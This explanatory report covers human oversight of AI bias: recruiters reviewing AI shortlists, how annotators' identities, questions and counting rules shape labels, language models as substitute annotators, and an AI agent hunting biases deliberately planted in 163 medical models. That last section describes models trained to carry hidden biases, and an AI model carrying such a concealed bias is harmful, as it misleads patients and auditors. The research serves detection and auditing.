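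These are useful checks of the software, but they don't test human oversight because no committee took part. Reviewers save time by stopping early, but the protection against unfair ordering depends on their reading to the end. If a tired committee read the bottom half of the pile less carefully, the suggested order would become closer to a decision. The software also prompts reviewers to look again when their label differs sharply from its score. This could catch mistakes or persuade reviewers to change a correct label, and the audit doesn't show which is more common.

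### Why the experiments and the field study seem to conflict

Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the AI's suggestions, whereas participants in the two hiring experiments had to choose from the candidates in front of them. This difference matters because the gain in balance at Jobindex came from the searches recruiters ran after seeing the AI's list. The people they contacted from the list itself were slightly less balanced (0.791) than those contacted by recruiters who had skipped it (0.813). Approving or rejecting suggestions is closer to what many employers mean by human review, and for that step the field evidence is much less favourable than the overall result.

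The reviewers in each study also saw different information about the candidates. The résumés in the University of Washington study made race prominent, and participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw gender and nationality with a grade beside each. Jobindex's recruiters saw none of these, so they had less opportunity to act on a prejudice, but they also couldn't count the women on their list.

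Time is another likely factor. The University of Washington researchers gave participants under a minute per résumé to resemble real screening. Recruiters at Jobindex are told to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be why the gender balance varied so much from month to month, though they did not measure the effect of time directly. The Greek teachers' mistakes show that reviewers can err even when the answer is plain to see.

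More time would not make up for seeing too few cases. Each University of Washington participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. If the AI suggested two White men, nobody could tell from that one suggestion that it favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time. Severe bias was easier to suspect because it excluded a whole group at once.

The same limit applies to a reviewer with much more experience. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women. Someone who checks 50 applications from each group would expect to see 15 men and 12 women shortlisted, a difference that could easily be chance. The six-percentage-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 420 applications from each group. A careful reviewer could approve every recommendation for good reasons and never have grounds to suspect the tool. Similarly, the disparities at pymetrics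 emerged only when researchers analysed thousands of applications by position.

Someone therefore has to count the results across many decisions, and that person needs information that the reviewer may be better off without. Mohammadi and colleagues note that their software can't do this because it is designed to have no information about applicants' identities, so the monitoring has to happen outside it. The Jobindex study shows that this is possible: recruiters worked without seeing names or gender, while a researcher at the company used first names to calculate the gender balance of the lists they produced.

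## Choosing the reviewers, the question and the rule for combining answers

Software can count how often a tool shortlists women, but researchers have to ask people whether a phrase insults those it describes. The result depends on whom they ask, how they word the question, and how they combine the answers.

### How reviewers' identities and beliefs change their ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 US crowd workers rate the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that did not target any group. The workers then answered questions about their identity and attitudes.

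Black workers found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White workers did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Beliefs made a much bigger difference. Ratings of how racist these posts were had a correlation of −0.57 with workers' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings. Part of this correlation is nearly circular, because the scale covers denial of racial inequality and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist. Even so, a panel balanced by race can have lopsided opinions.

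A follow-up study was closer to ordinary practice, with 173 workers rating 571 posts. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black workers rated each post. Beliefs affected ratings of the anti-Black posts in the same direction, but more weakly. Conservative workers rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberal workers did. The researchers had expected that White workers would rate the dialect more harshly than Black workers would, but found no such difference in either study.

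Later studies differ on how much a reviewer's group matters. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language with a method that allows for each reviewer's tendency to rate high or low. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no reviewer characteristic, such as gender or race, had a clear effect by itself. Some characteristics mattered in combination with the wording of a comment. For example, hateful words influenced older reviewers' ratings more than younger reviewers'.

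Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that gender and race consistently help to explain why ratings split into opposing camps. This finding and Maurer and colleagues' can both be true, because a group can rate some comments higher and others lower than everyone else does and still have a similar average. The teams also used different datasets, and Maurer and colleagues' method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero.

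The right panel depends on the material, so a team that reviews several kinds of content may need several panels. The team also has to ask reviewers for sensitive information. Sap and colleagues used full attitude questionnaires in their first study but cut each scale to a single question in the second. The shorter version saves time but measures each attitude less precisely.

### When disagreement is information

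In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning. They argue that standard practice treats disagreement as noise and removes it by majority vote or a statistical model, which discards the views of people who notice something others miss. Their review groups papers by theme and doesn't measure how often the dissenters were right. Some disagreement is error, as when a tired worker misreads a post, so a team needs a way to distinguish errors from things other reviewers missed.

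One approach is to check whether the ratings have more than one peak. Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very toxic). Four choose 1, three choose 5, and one each chooses 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.8, close to a rating that only one person gave. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a measure that can be written as

polarisation = largest rise in votes beyond the main peak / height of the main peak

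The main peak is the four votes for 1. The largest rise beyond it is from one vote for 4 to three votes for 5, so the score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A distribution with a single peak scores 0.

Now suppose the five lowest ratings came from men and the five highest from women. Each group has only one peak and scores 0, so gender explains the split. With only ten people, a neat split can also occur by chance, so Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare the real groups with random groups of the same sizes.

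They estimate that this takes at most about 20 reviewers per comment, while many datasets have three to five. One dataset they examined had 17,280 reviewers but only about five ratings per comment. Pooling ratings across comments doesn't solve the problem, because if women object to one comment and men to another, the combined ratings have two peaks for both groups and the gender difference disappears.

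### Personal feelings, written rules and society's stereotypes

The wording of the question determines what kind of disagreement a study can find. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 reviewers into three groups and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
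|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking reviewers about criteria instead of feelings made a difference only when they also had detailed guidelines. Reviewers given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views.

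Reviewers in the last group agreed so often because they were all applying the belief of whoever wrote the guidelines, which doesn't mean that their labels were more accurate. Röttger and colleagues recommend guidelines for a company that has to enforce one policy, and the personal question for researchers who want to know what people think. Outsiders can read and challenge guidelines. But guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn, and they can leave out a minority's view if nobody from that minority helped to write them.

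Reviews of bias often ask about society's stereotypes, but the answers don't show whether a stereotype does harm. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) give the example of pairing "French" with "intelligent", a stereotype that hardly anyone would want engineers to address first. They therefore collected separate ratings of offensiveness.

*SAFARI* (2026), a project on stereotypes in sub-Saharan Africa, also asked separate questions. Its interviewers asked people which stereotypes they knew in their society and community, then had them rate how offensive each one was and, optionally, how widespread. These ratings can distinguish a very offensive stereotype that few people hold from a mild one that nearly everyone knows. The method is slow, since a 15-minute interview produced at most 10 to 15 stereotypes.

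Reviewers rely more on their own views when they judge harm than when they report a stereotype, so the choice of panel matters more for questions about harm. For example, one participant in Alexander and colleagues' audit objected to a portrayal of women as fearful, while another found it realistic. A general panel can say whether a stereotype is well known, but the people it describes can better judge how it affects them.

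Where reviewers live can matter too. Jha and colleagues compared North Americans' answers about stereotypes with answers from people in the regions the stereotypes described, and found substantial differences. However, it is hard to find local reviewers for every country. The project had 89 reviewers from 16 countries for stereotypes about 178 countries, and many of them therefore judged stereotypes about a neighbouring country.

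The order of questions can change the results. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which reviewers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when a question about offensive language came before it. People who have already called a tweet offensive may feel less need to call it hateful. Varying the order takes almost no extra work and shows how much the results depend on it.

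### Yes or no, matching and paired choices

A yes-or-no question is quick and gives a verdict on each item, but the verdict depends on how readily each reviewer says yes. Matching, as in Swinger and colleagues' experiment, doesn't invite people to agree, but it takes more preparation, because reviewers need several groups to choose from and must know enough about all of them. The studies that used these formats differed in their materials, so their agreement rates don't show which format is better.

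Paired choices, in which reviewers pick the worse of two posts, avoid the problem of personal thresholds because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can agree on the answer. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) compared paired choices with majority voting, mainly in a computer simulation of reviewers with different standards. Paired choices produced more accurate labels in most conditions where opinions varied. They also exaggerated shared prejudice less.

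Majority voting exaggerates a modest prejudice. If 60% of people would call a harmless post toxic because of the writer's ethnicity, a majority of 25 randomly chosen reviewers would call it toxic about 85% of the time. Paired choices reduce this effect but don't remove the prejudice. The simulation took the population's average opinion as the correct answer, so it can't show that paired choices help when most people are wrong.

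The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Participants in Alexander and colleagues' study ranked 306 cases, which form 46,665 pairs, but made only 8,010 choices. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that a random selection of pairs is enough, and that the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of items.

Another way to save effort is to show people four items and ask which ranks highest and which lowest. *Ruddit* (2021), which used this method to rate how offensive online comments were, explains that if A is the most offensive and D the least, that one answer settles five of the six pairs, leaving only B and C undecided. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested the method on the emotional tone of words and phrases and found that about three answers per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term on an ordinary scale. Reliable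 here means that repeating the exercise gives similar scores, which would also happen if the reviewers shared a bias.

A ranking always has something at the top, even if nothing on the list is harmful. A team deciding whether to release a model still needs someone to say how far down the list the serious problems go.

### How a counting rule can hide a minority's answer

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a crowd, and reviewers are checking a slur that mainly its members recognise. Each member flags the slur with probability 0.9, and everyone else flags it with probability 0.1. The chance that a randomly drawn reviewer flags it is

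0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Ten random reviewers would produce 1.8 flags on average. If the rule requires at least five, the threshold that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported, the chance of reaching it is

P(5 or more) = sum of C(10, k) × 0.18ᵏ × 0.82¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k reviewers out of ten. The terms for five, six and seven flags are 0.0177, 0.0032 and 0.0004, and the rest are negligible. The total is about 2%, so the panel would almost always pass the slur as harmless.

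Now put five members of the group on the panel with five other people. All five members flag the slur with probability 0.590, which is enough by itself. Exactly four do so with probability 0.328, and then at least one of the others has to agree (0.410). Exactly three do so with probability 0.073, and then at least two of the others have to agree (0.081). Adding these up gives

0.590 + 0.328 × 0.410 + 0.073 × 0.081 ≈ 0.73

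The same threshold now catches the slur about 73% of the time.

The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose members also flag a harmless term with probability 0.4, because it resembles an insult they have heard, while others still flag it with probability 0.1. The table shows how often different panels would flag each term.

| Panel and rule | Slur | Harmless term |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random reviewers, at least five flags | 2% | 0.5% |
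| Ten random reviewers, at least two flags | 56% | 38% |
| Five members and five others, at least five flags | 73% | 6% |
| Five members only, at least four flags | 92% | 9% |

In a list of 1,000 terms that included ten slurs, the mixed panel would find about seven of the slurs and also flag about 63 harmless terms. That is acceptable if someone checks the 70 flagged terms afterwards, but much less acceptable if software deletes every post that contains one. Lowering the threshold for a random panel instead would find fewer slurs and flag nearly 400 harmless terms.

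A panel of only members of the group it targets does best at catching this slur, but only because the team already knew which group to ask. The same panel could easily miss an insult aimed at someone else. Real groups are also less uniform than in this example.

Reporting answers by group keeps information that a total loses. "Five of five members and none of the others" suggests a slur that outsiders don't recognise, while "five of ten" has many possible explanations. But the groups have to be large enough to support the comparison. With only five members in a group, four would flag the harmless term about 9% of the time.

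Disagreement among reviewers is also worth keeping when nobody knows which group matters. Three reviewers judged each association in *SeeGULL*. At least one of them recognised a stereotype in 7,750 associations about nationalities, but all three did so in only 1,171. Jha and colleagues published the individual answers, so users can choose their own threshold. They might accept one reviewer's answer when looking for possible problems, but require all three to agree when they need well-established stereotypes.

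### Pay, screening and strain

Larger and more varied panels cost more. Jha and colleagues spent $23,100 on answers from three reviewers for each association. At the same rate, 20 reviewers for each association would cost about $154,000. They paid the company that supplied the reviewers between $8.22 an hour in India and $28.35 in Australia, so budgets can also influence where a project recruits.

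Hourly pay has ranged from less than $1 in Hu and Strout's study to about $19 in Alexander and colleagues' audit. The tasks were too different for their results to show what better pay achieves. How workers are paid probably also matters. Swinger and colleagues paid a bonus for matching the majority, which gave workers a reason to withhold unusual answers. Munir and colleagues describe a similar pressure without a bonus, when workers in insecure jobs give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay.

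Screening can have the same effect if it rewards agreement. In the slur example, ten random reviewers nearly always reach the verdict "harmless". A member of the group would disagree with that verdict 90% of the time, and other reviewers only 10% of the time. A platform that removed workers who often disagreed with the majority would therefore remove the people who recognised the slur. Exams can also narrow a panel, as the exam on names may have done for Swinger and colleagues. Attention checks, which Sap and colleagues used, are safer as long as the correct answers don't depend on a reviewer's opinions.

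Reading offensive material can also harm reviewers. Sap and colleagues cite research showing that content moderation can cause significant psychological harm. The mixed panel makes this harder to avoid because a group that would normally supply one reviewer in ten now supplies five, so its members read about five times as much abuse directed at people like themselves. A project can shorten sessions or let people skip items, but it should not count a skipped item as a vote for "harmless".

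### Language models as substitute reviewers

Using a language model instead of a panel of people costs far less and spares reviewers the distress of reading abuse. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models could stand in for people from particular groups. They told four models from 2023 to speak as members of 16 groups, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people paid $12 an hour.

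On questions about people's lives and politics, models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like the group itself. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border. According to the researchers, this happens because training text rarely records who wrote it, and outsiders often write the passages that name a group. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five possible categories.

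The researchers accept that models could do some labelling that would be too expensive by hand. They found no sign of this misportrayal when models labelled toxic language, but that was because changing the stated identity made little difference to the answers. A model that answers "as a Black reviewer" much as it would answer anyway doesn't add a Black reviewer's perspective. More detailed descriptions may not help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which used five datasets with up to nine facts about each reviewer, reports that adding more facts can reduce a model's agreement with people.

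A team also can't replace a panel by running one model many times. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, which varied the order of questions, the number of tweets per request and whether the model also stated its confidence. Repeating the same design gave nearly the same labels, with a typical agreement of 0.91 after correcting for chance. Agreement fell to 0.76 between designs, and to 0.54 between the models and the majority of human reviewers.

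Models labeled between 14.5% and 53% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and design. Changing the design shifted models' overall results about twice as much as it shifted people's, although the designs used for models and people were not identical. No single correction would fix this, because grouping tweets in batches of six raised the share of hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. The models' stated confidence was a better guide to whether they would repeat an answer than to whether people would agree with it.

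### AI agents that search for planted biases

Using a model to search for bias is more promising than having it vote on bias, because someone can check what it finds. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained 163 small medical models to have one bias each, then tested an AI agent on them. Some models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some gave Asian patients low doses, and some chose aggressive treatment for young patients.

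The agent was told that a model might be biased, but not how. It began with ten of the model's answers to medical questions. Three involved the group that the planted bias concerned, two came from similar questions with that detail changed, and five were unrelated. The agent could then write its own cases, for example to test whether the answer changed with the patient's age. Another model scored the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5 against a description of the planted bias.

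The agent was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. This matched how often the medical models' written reasoning revealed each bias. When the models chose a biased answer, their reasoning explicitly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. Like the people who reviewed job candidates, the agent had the most trouble when the material it reviewed gave little sign of the bias.

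The agent also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns even though its instructions encouraged it to use most of them. In one case, a tool meant to make a model more honest produced a false mention of the drug lithium. The agent spent one whole attempt on a possible link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested age.

The agent was an open model that Wang, Bau and Wallace chose partly for its low cost, so a stronger model might search better. The test was easier than a real audit in some ways, since the agent started with examples of the bias. Because every model had a planted bias, the results don't show how often the agent would report a bias that wasn't there.

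Having software search widely and people judge the results uses the strengths of both. Jha and colleagues used language models to generate 80,977 possible stereotypes, more than any panel could have thought of in an interview, and then had people review the most distinctive ones. False leads do little harm at this stage because reviewers can reject them.

Reviewers have to do more than quickly approve the machine's answers. Munir and colleagues warn that people who only check a machine's labels tend to confirm any plausible suggestion, much as reviewers defer to AI advice about job candidates. A matching task reduces this risk by hiding the machine's answer. But it can't reveal a bias that the search never proposed, such as the age bias that the agent failed to test, so some reviewers should look for biases before they see the machine's list.
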